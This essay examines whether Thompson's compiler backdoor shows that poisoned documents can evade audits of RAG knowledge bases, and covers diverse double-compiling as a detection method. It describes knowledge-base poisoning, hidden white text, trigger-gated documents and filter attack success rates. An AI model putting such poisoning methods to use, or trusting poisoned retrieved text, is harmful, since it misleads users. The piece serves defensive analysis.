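# Does Thompson's compiler backdoor show that a poisoned document can survive an audit of a RAG knowledge base?

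## What a knowledge-base audit checks, and the claim to be tested

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by retrieving relevant passages from a set of stored documents, its knowledge base, and giving them to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a protective filter for such systems, describes RAG as the default design for enterprise question answering and identifies its weak point as the model's treatment of every retrieved passage as trustworthy. Anyone who can get a document into the knowledge base therefore has some influence over the answers.

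A poisoned document is one that somebody has placed in a knowledge base to make the system answer or act wrongly. The obvious precaution is a content audit, in which people or software search the stored documents for harmful or false ones. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends regular audits of this kind.

A result in computer security seems to cast doubt on how much such an audit can establish. A compiler turns source code, which people read, into the binary that a computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler whose binary inserted a backdoor into the Unix login program and re-inserted its own tampering whenever someone recompiled the compiler from clean source. Neither program's source code showed any trace of this, and Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification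 or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code.

Whether that lesson applies to documents depends on what a knowledge-base audit checks. Understanding those checks requires knowing what happens to a document after someone uploads it.

### From file to answer

A company's expenses policy might be a PDF of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work* describes the usual sequence, in which software first converts the file to plain text. There are then two versions of the policy, and the extracted text may not match what a person sees on the page. In OWASP's example, white text on a white background is invisible to someone reading the file but appears as ordinary text in the extracted version.

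The system then cuts the text into passages. In the hosted service that OpenAI's *Retrieval* documents, the default passage is 800 tokens long and overlaps its neighbour by 400, so the policy becomes 19 passages and most of its sentences appear in two of them. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text and lets software measure its similarity to other texts. AWS prints an example that begins 0.041, 0.056, −0.018, from which a reader can learn nothing. The system stores the embeddings in an index, with a pointer from each passage to its original document.

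All this happens before anyone asks anything. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too, and a component called the retriever scores every stored passage against it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, give the standard rule. Write *q* for the query, *p* for a passage, *E* for the embedding model and *sim* for a measure of similarity:

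score(*q*, *p*) = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*p*))

The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. A common choice for *sim* is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as the angle widens to 90 degrees.

Suppose an employee asks "How long do I have to claim travel expenses?" and the system uses *k* = 2. The passages and scores here are invented.

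| Passage | Score | In the top 2? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Staff must submit travel claims within 30 days of returning. | 0.81 | Yes |
| B. Staff may submit travel claims up to 90 days after returning. | 0.79 | Yes |
| C. The travel desk books flights and hotels for all staff. | 0.46 | No |

Let A be the company's real rule and B a poisoned document. The model receives both and may pick either figure or point out the conflict. With *k* = 1, it would receive only A. But a differently worded question, such as "Can I still claim for a trip I took two months ago?", might give A a score of 0.70 and B a score of 0.74, and with *k* = 1 the model would then receive only the false rule. The stored text is the same in both cases. A score depends on both the query and the passage, so nobody can determine it from the passage alone.

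It is also hard to guess a text's similarity score from its wording. OpenAI gives real scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% on embedding similarity, though it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the largest word overlap, 40%, but scores 28% on embedding similarity.

In the last step, the system puts the retrieved passages into a prompt with the question and the operator's instructions, and the generator, which is the language model, writes the answer. OpenAI's service returns 10 passages by default and at most 50, so the generator receives only a tiny part of a large knowledge base for any one question. In OpenAI's file search tool, the model decides when to search. The retrieval service can also rewrite a question before scoring it, for instance by reducing a full sentence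 about the height of an office building to four keywords, so the query that selects the passages may differ from the one the user typed. A retrieval log records which passages the model received for each query, and OWASP recommends keeping such logs in a form that nobody can alter.

### What each kind of check examines

People use "audit" for several activities that look at different points along this chain.

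| Check | Object it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every document | The original files, or the text extracted from them | Ranking and answers |
| Reading a sample | Some of those files or texts | All the other documents, as well as ranking and answers |
| Automatic filter on the store | The text or embeddings of all stored documents | What the generator does with a passage |
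| Automatic filter at retrieval | The passages retrieved for one query | Everything that query did not retrieve |
| Query test | The system's answers to chosen questions | Questions nobody chose |

Reading every document is in theory the most thorough of these checks, but few organisations with a large knowledge base will pay for it. Financial auditors have long faced the same problem. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, allows auditors to accept some uncertainty because the cost and time of examining all the data are seldom justified.

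But sampling works better for auditing financial accounts than for finding a poisoned document. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who checks 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole set. This works when the errors in the sample are roughly proportional to those in the population. If one document in a knowledge base of 10,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including it, and an auditor would have to read 9,500 documents to have a 95% chance.

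Automatic filtering removes most of the cost of reading every document. Which documents a filter examines depends on where it runs in the RAG system. Tran and colleagues describe filters that clean the stored collection, for example by looking for documents that form unusual clusters by meaning. The TRIS filter runs between the retriever and the generator and examines only the passages just retrieved for a query, 50 at a time in the main experiments, so it has not examined a poisoned document that no query has yet retrieved.

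Bin Munir and colleagues measured the filter by attack success rate, the share of tested queries on which the system does what the attacker wanted. On a standard set of factual questions, the filter cut this rate from 67% to 3% against an attacker with no access to the retriever's internals. Against an attacker with that access, a configuration that also asks a language model to judge the passages cut it from about 74% to 27.8%. In most of the remaining successful attacks, the filter presumably examined a poisoned passage and let it through. The design allows some of these misses, because the filter keeps any passage the language-model check cannot judge. Otherwise it would throw away good evidence whenever the check was unsure or failed to respond.

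In a query test, the tester puts sample questions to the whole system and examines the answers, without inspecting the documents. This is the only check in the table that observes the harm directly, but it covers only the questions asked. A trigger-gated document, which the retriever returns only when the query contains a particular trigger, will not affect any of the answers if no test question contains that trigger.

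Checking a document's origin is a useful addition to a content audit but a poor replacement for one. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists ways to authenticate a document, including metadata, digital signatures and hashes (short fingerprints that change if the file changes). These can establish who supplied a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether its contents are true, so an insider's poisoned document could pass all of them.

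### Three ways to survive a check

When tampering gets past an inspection, one of three things has happened.

The bad passage may have been *absent* from what was inspected. Someone who looks at PDFs on a screen will not see white text on a white background. OpenAI also warns that search results may include content from a removed file for a short time after it is removed, so an inspector checking the current list of files could find nothing wrong while the retriever was still returning the bad passage.

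It may have been present but *unread*. This is the fate of most documents under sampling.

Or it may have been read but *unrecognised*. An auditor opens the document containing passage B, sees an ordinary sentence about a 90-day limit, and moves on because they don't know the real limit is 30 days.

The PCAOB makes nearly the same distinctions for financial audits. It separates the risk of examining only a sample from all other ways of missing an error. One of those is choosing a procedure that cannot reveal the error, and the PCAOB's example is that confirming a company's recorded debts will not reveal unrecorded ones. Another is failing to recognise a misstatement in a document the auditor did examine, which the PCAOB notes would make the procedure ineffective even if the auditor examined every item.

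The remedy depends on why the inspector missed the tampering. Reading more helps if the tampered text went unread. If the tampering was absent from the object inspected, the inspector has to look at a different object. If the inspector read the tampered text but didn't recognise the tampering, they need better knowledge or a better test. For passage B, a current copy of the expenses rules would have been enough.

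Some poisoned documents, a borderline case that will come up repeatedly, look harmless to a reader and do damage only because of how the retriever ranks them or how the generator responds to them. If the inspected text includes the text that causes the harm, the tampering was present but the reader could not recognize it, however closely they read. Tampering is "absent" only when the inspected object contains none of it.

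### The claim in two forms

Others have brought Thompson's compiler and poisoned documents together before, without quite making a claim about audits. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, warn that RAG systems can take in poisoned documents, and they describe the situation of AI agents (models that use tools in a loop) as Thompson's attack "all over again". Their concern is with compromises that last through successive phases of training, and with chat histories and caches in which poisoned state leads to poisoned output and then to more poisoned state. Miyara, in *Trusting Trust in the Age of AI*, an essay written with the company Chaos Labs, likens compromised retrieval sources to Thompson's compiler but does not ask whether an inspection of the documents would find them. Nobody appears to have defended the claim about audits in print, so there is no canonical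 wording of it to test. It comes in a strong form and a weak one:

- Strong form: Thompson's result shows that document audits cannot find a well-made poisoned document.
- Weak form: Thompson's result shows that a passed inspection does not prove a system clean.

The strong form of the claim is that an audit cannot detect a poisoned document. Thompson's argument works because a reader of source code cannot find what the source code does not contain. It supports the strong form only if whatever does the harm in a knowledge base is similarly missing from the text an audit inspects. If the poisoned text is there and auditors fail to recognise it, audits might fail just as often in practice, but for a different reason, and a better auditor could catch more.

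If a "well-made" poisoned document just means one that can pass an audit, the strong form of the claim is true by definition and needs no evidence from compilers. A fair test has to judge the document's quality by something else, most naturally its attack success rate.

The weak form requires much less, because a single compromised system that passes inspection is enough to show that passing does not prove a system clean. People can dispute how much Thompson's result adds to the case for the weak form, since inspections can also fail for ordinary reasons.

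Arguments by analogy in this area also tend to slide from one object to another. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, object that the single word "poisoning" covers attacks on training data, retrieval collections, tool descriptions and stored memories, which differ in their consequences and call for different defences. Putting the same four questions to every case, whether it concerns a compiler, a document or an agent, makes a slide of this kind easier to notice:

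1. What did the check inspect?
2. What did the harm?
3. What kept the tampering in place?
4. Where could someone have seen it?

For passage B, the auditor inspected the text of the stored documents. One false sentence caused the harm once the retriever had ranked it highly enough to put it in the prompt. The file stayed in the knowledge base only because nobody deleted it. Someone could have seen the false sentence in the file, the extracted text, the retrieval log, or the answer that gave an employee the figure of 90 days.

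## Thompson's compiler: a backdoor absent from the source code

The idea behind the compiler backdoor was about ten years old when Thompson published it. He had read of it in an Air Force critique of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, but he could no longer find the document and asked readers for the reference. The critique was Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 analysis of the weaknesses of Multics. As Karger and Schell (2002) recount in *Thirty Years Later*, they gave him a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

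Part of their project was to test whether someone could plant hidden entrances, or trap doors, in an operating system and have the manufacturer ship them to customers. They planted one in the development system at MIT, and Honeywell, which sold Multics, distributed it to a computer in the Pentagon. It was harmless as installed, but changing a single instruction would have made it usable. Their published report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during an intensive security audit at General Motors.

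Karger and Schell's trap doors were patches to binary files and left the source code unchanged. Recompiling the system from source would remove them, so Karger and Schell suggested that customers do so, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code for that purpose. But they also described a way to defeat this remedy. A tampered compiler could insert trap doors into the operating system whenever someone compiled it, so recompiling would spread them. The Multics compiler for the PL/I language was itself written in PL/I, so it could also preserve the tampering by detecting when it was compiling itself. They thought this much more complex than an ordinary trap door but "quite practical to implement" (quoted in Wheeler, 2010, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, first published in 2005). Thompson implemented it for Unix and the C language.

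### A program that prints itself

The tampering must include a complete description of itself if the compiler is to insert it into each new copy of the compiler. This is possible, although it seems to require endless text, because a program that stores its own text would also have to store the stored copy, and so on.

Thompson began his lecture with the solution, which he knew from a college game of writing the shortest program that outputs an exact copy of its own source. The program stores its text once, with a gap in it, and uses the stored text twice. Russ Cox, who worked on the Go programming language, gives a one-line example in Python in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), on his blog research!rsc:

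```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half of the line stores a template under the name `s`. The second half fills the template's gap, marked `%r`, with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. (The doubled percent sign prints as a single one.) The output matches the line above exactly. The template doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, because the program inserts the copy only when it runs.

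Programmers now call such a program a quine. Thompson needed two of its properties. Another program can easily write a quine, and a quine can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest of its code. In his printed example, the extra material was a harmless comment.

### A value that only the binary holds

C programmers type `\n` for the new-line character, and a C compiler replaces it with that character's number, which is 10 in ASCII. Because the compiler is itself written in C, its source code can contain a line that means "on `\n`, return `'\n'`". This circular definition works because the binary that compiles the line already contains the number 10 and puts it into the new binary, so the number need not appear in the source.

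Thompson showed how a value gets into this position by adding a second code, `\v`, for the vertical tab, whose ASCII number is 11.

| Step | Line in the compiler's source | Binary that compiles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On `\v`, return `'\v'` | Old | An error, because the old binary has no value for `\v` |
| 2 | On `\v`, return 11 | Old | A new binary that handles `\v` |
| 3 | On `\v`, return `'\v'` | New | A binary that handles `\v`, built from source without the 11 |

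From step 3 onwards, the number passes from one binary to the next, and someone reading the current source code cannot find it. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

None of this is malicious, but it means that a binary depends on more than its source code. In Wheeler's notation, c(*s*, *b*) is the binary that results from compiling source *s* with compiler binary *b*, so someone who audits *s* has looked at only one of the two inputs. If the programmer had mistyped 11 as 12 in step 2 and then gone on to step 3, every later compiler would produce the wrong character for `\v`, even though its source code would look correct.

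### Two triggers

Thompson first changed the compiler to check whether the source code it was compiling matched a pattern in the Unix login program. When it did, the compiler produced a login program that accepted either the user's real password or a particular password Thompson knew, so he could log in as any user. He remarked that the change would not go unnoticed for long, since even a casual reader of the compiler's source would be suspicious.

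Thompson could have deleted the change from the source and kept the tampered binary, but that would have worked only until somebody recompiled the compiler. A binary with just the login trigger compiles the compiler's own source faithfully, so it would produce a clean compiler, which would then build a clean login program.

The second change dealt with this by matching a pattern in the compiler's own source code and inserting the code for both changes, using the self-printing technique to supply the text. Let *S* be the clean source of the compiler, *S\** the same source with both changes added, *L* the clean source of the login program, and *B*₀ an honest compiler binary.

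| Step | Source | Compiler binary used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | *S\** | *B*₀ | *B*₁, with both triggers |
| First rebuild | *S* | *B*₁ | *B*₂, with both triggers |
| Second rebuild | *S* | *B*₂ | *B*₃, with both triggers |
| Login program | *L* | *B*₃ | A login program with the backdoor |

After the preparation, Thompson installs *B*₁ as the official compiler and restores the clean source. Whoever carries out the first rebuild may have read every line of *S* and correctly found it clean. The honest binary *B*₀ would have turned *S* into a clean compiler, but when *B*₁ compiles *S*, the second trigger fires and adds both triggers to the program, so *B*₂ behaves like a compiler built honestly from *S\**. The same thing happens in every later rebuild, because if *B*ₙ contains both triggers, so does the next binary, c(*S*, *B*ₙ).

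The source code contained the backdoor only during the preparation, which an attacker can carry out in private. Wheeler describes a variant for an attacker who can change the official source code but not the binaries. The attacker adds the self-copying code to one version of the source and removes it from the next. Anyone who examined every change to the source would see the code, but someone who read only the earliest and latest versions would not.

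### Running the original code

Thompson said at a Linux conference in March 2023 that he had been waiting ever since the paper for someone to ask him for the backdoor's code. Cox asked that September and received it. Another copy had gone unnoticed among tapes that Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's collaborator on Unix, gave to an archivist in 1997. Cox dates the program to between June 1974 and June 1975, so it was at least eight years old when Thompson gave his lecture in October 1983.

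The backdoor consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares the self-copying part. It works on plain text, inserting its own text when it reads particular lines of source code. Cox had imagined that it would work on the compiler's internal representation of a program.

Cox ran Thompson's compiler on a simulator of Unix's Sixth Edition. A compiler without the backdoor turned the clean compiler source into a binary of 10,724 bytes. The backdoored compiler turned the same source into a binary of 12,918 bytes, about 20% larger. This binary differed from the compiler that produced it in six bytes, but only because the binary includes the name of the source file, which Cox had changed. When he used the new binary to compile the clean source again, the result was identical to it. He then installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt both it and the login program from clean source, and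 logged in as the system's administrator with the secret password.

A suspicious user might have the compiler recompile its own source and compare the output with the compiler they already have. The backdoored compiler passes this check because the two files are identical. Wheeler's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, makes the same point about the "bootstrap test" that many compiler developers run, in which a compiler rebuilds itself repeatedly and they compare successive results. The test catches many accidental errors, but a tampered compiler can pass it.

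The extra 2,194 bytes would be obvious to anyone who also had the clean binary, but someone with only the backdoored one would have no reason to think 12,918 bytes was the wrong size.

Cox also wrote a modern version for the Go compiler. After he deleted his changes and rebuilt the compiler from clean source, a program that should have printed "hello, world" printed "backdoored!" instead. Wheeler cites a real attack on compilers, the Win32.Induc virus, discovered in 2009, which modified installed copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled. Cox thinks attackers have little need for a method as elaborate as Thompson's, because almost nobody checks that the binaries they download match the published source code.

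### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson tried the backdoor on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group, who ran their own Unix systems at Bell Labs. He said in his 2023 talk that he got somebody to "steal" the compiler from him in a controlled way, then tracked whether they found the backdoor. People who were there disagree about what happened next.

The earliest accounts are two messages from November 1982, one by Ritchie and one by John Mashey, who used one of the affected systems. Plotnick (1983) reposted both in *Need trojan horse info*. A discussion on a Unix history mailing list, *Thompson trojan put into practice*, includes later recollections from Thompson (2021), Linderman (2021) and McIlroy (2021). Cox and Wheeler were not involved and relied on what others told them or wrote.

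| Account | What attracted attention | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie, 1982 | He does not say | After several months, someone copied a binary from another system |
| Mashey, 1982 | A name in the binary's list of symbols that never appeared in the source | The users found the backdoor |
| Thompson, 2021 | The compiler grew by one byte each time the group recompiled it | They broke the self-copying, perhaps without realising what it was |
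| Linderman, 2021 | A subroutine in the symbol list with no counterpart in the source, which Larry Wehr found, possibly after noticing the extra byte | He does not say |
| McIlroy, 2021 | He does not say | The group found the backdoor without looking for it |
| Wheeler, 2005 | Nothing | Nobody ever detected the attack |
| Cox, 2023 | The compiler grew with each rebuild | The group broke the self-copying and ended up with a clean compiler |

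Some of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish between noticing a problem and understanding it. Cox's account requires only that the group noticed something was wrong, while Thompson doubts whether they understood what it was. Mashey says they did find it, but he doubts anyone would have known what had happened if Thompson hadn't left everything lying around on the research group's machine.

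Mashey's account deserves considerable weight because he was on the receiving end and wrote about seven years after the event, whereas the 2021 recollections came more than 45 years after it. Linderman remembers the same clue. The surviving code is consistent with their accounts, since it adds separately named functions to the compiler, and their names would normally appear in a symbol list. In 2021 Thompson said only that he was not sure whether the group ever realised, though in 2023 he said more firmly that they had not. On balance, Wheeler is probably wrong to say, as he does again in his dissertation, that nobody detected the attack.

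Ritchie's account of how the backdoor ended is harder to reconcile with the others. Mashey's message suggests that the backdoor reached more than one PWB machine, so perhaps it ended differently on different machines.

The extra byte came from a bug that, Thompson told Cox, added one unnecessary zero byte to a stored piece of text at each rebuild. Sixth Edition Unix rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes, so Cox reckons the file would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild. The version Cox ran doesn't have this bug, and Thompson did not keep the one that did.

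None of these people describes anyone finding the backdoor by reading source code, as we would expect from Thompson's argument. Both clues came from the binary. Anyone who listed the directory could see the file size, and someone found the unexplained name by comparing the binary's symbols with the source.

### Triggers, payloads and non-discovery

According to Wheeler, the attack depends on triggers, payloads and non-discovery. A trigger is a condition, chosen by the attacker, under which the malicious event happens. A payload is the code that carries out the event. Non-discovery means that the victims don't find out. To be useful to the attacker, the attack needs at least two triggers, one to set off a payload that benefits the attacker and one to set off a payload that copies the tampering into future compilers.

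Ordinary testing is weak against this attack because the backdoor acts only on its triggers. A tester can compile thousands of programs with Thompson's compiler and get correct results, unless they include the login program or the compiler itself. Even the compromised login program behaves correctly for anyone who types a normal password. Wheeler notes that a tampered compiler's general behaviour does not look unusual, since compilers are supposed to take in source code and produce binaries.

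The same dependence on particular conditions makes the attack what Wheeler calls fragile. If a trigger fires at the wrong moment, somebody may notice. If the compiler's developers happen to rewrite the lines that the second trigger matches, it doesn't fire, and the next rebuild produces a clean compiler, which ends the attack unless the attacker gets back in. Payloads can also go wrong, as the extra byte shows. But Wheeler warns defenders not to rely on this fragility. An attacker can include several triggers so that the attack survives if one fails, and programmers who run into strange behaviour may take it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

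His definition of non-discovery changed between the two works. In the paper, it means that victims *cannot* determine whether somebody has tampered with the binary. In the dissertation, it means that they *do not* detect the attack, and a footnote adds that even an attack discovered late may have been worthwhile for the attacker. The dissertation's definition fits the Bell Labs trial much better. The PWB group had everything they needed to find the backdoor, including a standard tool for listing symbols, but somebody had to use the tool and question the result.

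### What the argument needs

In terms of the four questions, a source audit of Thompson's system inspects the source code of the compiler and the login program. The harm comes from the login binary, which the compiler binary has altered. The second trigger preserves the tampering through every rebuild. Someone could find the tampering in either binary, but not in the source code, which is all the audit inspects.

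For the tampering to survive both a source audit and a rebuild, three conditions have to hold:

1. The inspected object is not the one that runs.
2. The running object builds its successor.
3. The defender has no independent compiler.

The first condition alone is enough to defeat a source audit. Karger and Schell's binary patches met it without any self-copying. Running programs directly from their source text moves the problem to the interpreter. Wheeler points out that the interpreter ultimately depends on machine code, which an attacker can tamper with.

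The second condition lets the backdoor survive when someone recompiles everything from the source they have just read. Without it, tampering in the compiler lasts only until the next rebuild. Go's developers have arranged their releases so that nobody has to rely on a compiler rebuilding itself. Anyone can start from Go 1.4, which is written in C, use it to compile Go 1.5, use that to compile Go 1.6, and so on up to the current version. A backdoor that exists only in the binary of a recent release cannot enter this chain, and Cox concludes that it cannot stay hidden. This assumes that the C compiler used at the start is free of backdoors.

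The third condition matters because compiling *S* with the honest binary *B*₀, or with any other compiler that lacks the two triggers, produces a clean binary. Wheeler says that Thompson's attack assumes only one compiler is available, and Wheeler's own method of detecting the attack uses a second compiler.

How well this condition held at Bell Labs depended on mundane circumstances. According to Mashey's message in Plotnick, C was changing so quickly that people could seldom compile Ritchie's newest compiler source with their old compiler, so they had to take the new binary along with the source. Mashey thought this helped the trap considerably. According to Ritchie, a clean binary from another machine finally removed the backdoor. The condition then no longer held, and nobody had to understand the attack for the fix to work.

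### Source code and other kinds of inspection

Thompson's best-known sentence is about "source-level" scrutiny. He said he could equally have chosen an assembler, a loader (which prepares a program to run) or microcode (the instructions built into the processor). He described bugs at lower levels as harder to detect, and a well-installed microcode bug as "almost impossible to detect". He also said that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves. That much broader statement concerns whom to trust, and someone can have good reason to distrust a program even if a careful enough inspection would show that it had been tampered with.

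Wheeler reports that Thompson's attack has led some technologists to doubt that computer systems can ever be secure. The best argument for their view is that people need a program to display a binary, and the compiler that built that program may have tampered with it. Wheeler says that Thompson did something like this at Bell Labs by also subverting the disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, so that even a person examining the binary could have missed the backdoor.

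The code that Cox ran has triggers only for the login program and the compiler, with nothing aimed at a disassembler. As a smaller precaution, which Ritchie also mentioned in 1982, the tampering is inactive when a user asks to see the intermediate text that the compiler produces before translating it. Perhaps another version went further. But an attacker who wants to deceive every tool has to know in advance which tools people will use, and needs a trigger and a payload for each, which gives the attack more ways to fail. If Mashey and Linderman remember correctly, nobody had tampered with the tool that listed the compiler's symbols.

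Douglas McIlroy, who worked with Thompson at Bell Labs, dismissed the idea that the backdoor was undetectable. In 2021, when someone on a mailing list described an academic project to build a compiler backdoor and prove that it could be discovered, McIlroy replied, "Of course it can be discovered if you look for it." He was impressed that the PWB group had found Thompson's backdoor without looking for it.

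Inspecting a compiler's binary can take a lot of work, though. Wheeler considers comparing the binary with its source by hand, but rejects this as impractical because compilers are large, complicated and constantly changing. Automating the comparison is also difficult, because modern compilers rearrange programs heavily to make them run faster, and the comparison tool would be about as complex as a compiler. These objections are much weaker for a binary of 12,918 bytes than for a present-day compiler.

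## Diverse double-compiling: how the compiler backdoor can be detected

Anyone can test a compiler for Thompson's backdoor without understanding its binary if they have another, unrelated compiler that can compile the same source code. Henry Spencer described the test in a short mailing-list post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and published the first demonstration in 2005.

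Part of the idea dates from November 1984, three months after Thompson's lecture appeared in print. Steve Draper suggested in the same journal that users compile their compiler's source with a different compiler to remove any backdoor, and then compile it again. This gives one user a clean compiler, but everyone else has to repeat the work. Diverse double-compiling avoids this by comparing the result with the original binary. The two should match exactly if the original has no backdoor, so one outsider can check a compiler that many people already use.

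### The procedure

We call the suspect binary *A*, the source code it supposedly came from *s*, and the independent compiler's binary *T*. As before, c(*s*, *T*) is the binary produced by compiling *s* with *T*.

1. Compile *s* with *T*, which gives c(*s*, *T*).
2. Compile *s* again with that result, which gives c(*s*, c(*s*, *T*)).
3. Compare the output of step 2 with *A*, bit for bit.

If the two are identical and the test's assumptions hold, *A* corresponds to *s* and contains nothing hidden. If they differ, either *A* contains something that does not come from *s* or one of the assumptions is false.

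The output of step 1 will almost never match *A*, and it doesn't have to. Two compilers choose different machine instructions for the same program, and they may even produce code for different processors. Wheeler's example is a C program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two sound compilers turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. A compiler is a program too, except that its output is another binary. So c(*s*, *T*) and an honest *A* differ internally but both carry out the instructions in *s*, and when each of them compiles *s* they should produce the same file. (One sentence in Wheeler's 2005 paper requires the output of step 1 to match as well, but the paper's own justification contradicts it.)

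This version of the test assumes that the makers of *A* built it with a compiler that came from the same source. Wheeler's dissertation extends the test to a compiler whose parent had different source code. The tester then compiles the parent's source in step 1 and *s* in step 2.

### A clean compiler and a backdoored one

Suppose someone at Bell Labs in 1975 had an unrelated C compiler and applied the test to Thompson's. The sizes of the two versions of *A* below come from Cox's run of the original code, and the size of c(*s*, *T*) is invented.

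| | If *A* is clean | If *A* is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Size of *A* | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| Does *A* reproduce itself from *s*? | Yes | Yes |
| Size of c(*s*, *T*) | 14,000 bytes | 14,000 bytes |
| Size of c(*s*, c(*s*, *T*)) | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Final comparison | Identical | Different |

The two compilations give the same results in both columns because neither uses *A*. Thompson's backdoor gets into a new compiler only when a backdoored compiler processes the source, and here none does. The test therefore supplies the clean binary that someone with only the backdoored compiler does not have.

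The second row is a preliminary check that Wheeler recommends. A backdoored compiler can pass it, but the check serves as a control for the main test. If *A* cannot reproduce itself under the tester's conditions, those conditions probably differ from the ones its makers used to build it, and the main test would fail for that reason alone.

If *T* has the same backdoor, both compilations would insert it, the final output would match the backdoored *A*, and the tester would wrongly conclude that *A* has no backdoor. Cox writes on research!rsc that a match means the two compilers are either both clean or both backdoored in the same way.

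### What the tester has to assume

The compiler must give the same output whenever it gets the same input. Many compilers don't, because they write the time, the name of a directory or the leftover contents of memory into their output. The tester also has to match every setting that affected the original build.

The comparison, the machine that performs it, and the copies of *A* and *s* must also be trustworthy. Wheeler suggests using an isolated computer that runs nothing else. A subverted file-comparison program would undermine the test. A subverted disassembler could deceive someone reading the binary, but it does no damage here because nobody has to read machine code.

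*T* must interpret the programming language as *s* requires, and it must not carry a backdoor that affects the test in the same way as one in *A*. It does not have to be safe for general use. It can be very slow, and it can even contain malicious code that does not affect the result. Because *T* needs to compile only one program, a defender could write a small compiler for the test and keep it secret.

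Wheeler lists several ways to make a shared backdoor less likely. The tester can choose a compiler from a different organisation, or one much older than *A*, since an attacker could hardly have given the older compiler a backdoor that targets a compiler that did not yet exist. They can also run the test on a different type of computer or rename things in the source code before step 1. Renaming could defeat the version of Thompson's backdoor that Cox ran, which looks for particular lines of text.

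The dissertation gives a formal proof that, if the assumptions hold, a match means the binary corresponds to the source. Whether *T* is free of the same backdoor has to be judged from evidence, and Wheeler compares the resulting confidence to a legal proof. Each test with another unrelated compiler increases that confidence.

### The demonstrations

Wheeler tested one compiler for the 2005 paper and added three for the dissertation.

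| Compiler tested | Independent compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22, a small C compiler | GCC 3.4.3 | Different at first, identical after two repairs |
| A correct Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Identical |
| A backdoored Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Different, because of the backdoor |
| The C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's icc 11.0 | Different at first, identical after a repair to the build process |

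Wheeler found the two causes of the initial mismatch for tcc only "after much effort". A bug made tcc choose longer but equivalent forms of some machine instructions. Tcc also stored a 10-byte number in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so their values depended on the environment in which the compiler ran. Neither fault was malicious or changed what the compiled code did in this case.

Wolfgang Goerigk wrote the two Lisp compilers, one correct and one malicious. Both compiled an ordinary factorial program correctly, and both reproduced themselves from the clean source. The result of double-compiling matched the correct compiler but not the malicious one. A listing of the differences showed code that looked for a login program and treated it specially, which a correct compiler would not need.

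To see whether the method worked at scale, Wheeler applied it to GCC, the standard C compiler on most Linux systems. His colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to reproduce the copies of GCC shipped with Fedora Linux, but the Fedora project had not recorded enough information about how it built them. Wheeler therefore compiled his own copy of GCC and tested that. The first comparison failed because GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers.

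The GCC result shows that the method can work on a large industrial compiler. However, Wheeler made the test binary himself for the purpose, and he left out the assembler and linker. The only backdoor in these demonstrations was in a small research compiler. Three of the four tests produced a mismatch at some stage, but only one of those mismatches came from tampering, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate and not yet evidence of an attack.

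### Go's chain of compilers

Nobody has to start from a recent Go binary, because Go can be built through a chain of releases that begins with Go 1.4, a C program. The chain can skip releases, but it keeps growing. Go 1.26 requires Go 1.24.6 or later to build, according to its release notes.

The ordinary build of a Go release also closely resembles double-compiling. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) describes three stages. An older release compiles the new source into toolchain1, toolchain1 compiles the same source into toolchain2, and toolchain2 compiles it into toolchain3. Toolchain1 and toolchain2 differ because different compilers produced them, but toolchain2 and toolchain3 must be identical. Those two would still match if the older release had passed a backdoor on to all three, which is why the chain back to C matters.

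The Go developers took years to get identical files. They had to remove influences as minor as how a sorting routine orders tied items, because a different version of the routine could order them differently and change the binary. Since Go 1.21, released in August 2023, the source code has been the only input that affects the result.

Andrew Ayer, who does not work for Google, Go's main backer, has tested this. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), on agwa.name, he describes building Go 1.4.3 from source, using it to build Go 1.17.13, and using that to build Go 1.20.14. He repeated the process on two versions of Linux with two C compilers, GCC and Clang, and got the same bytes every time. To survive this, a C compiler's backdoor would have to be in both compilers and have the same effect on Go.

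By October 2025, Ayer's service had also reproduced 2,672 official Go toolchains, covering every release since 1.21.0 on every supported system. The macOS files carry signatures made with Google's private key, so the service strips those signatures before comparing the files.

### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds in 2025 and 2026

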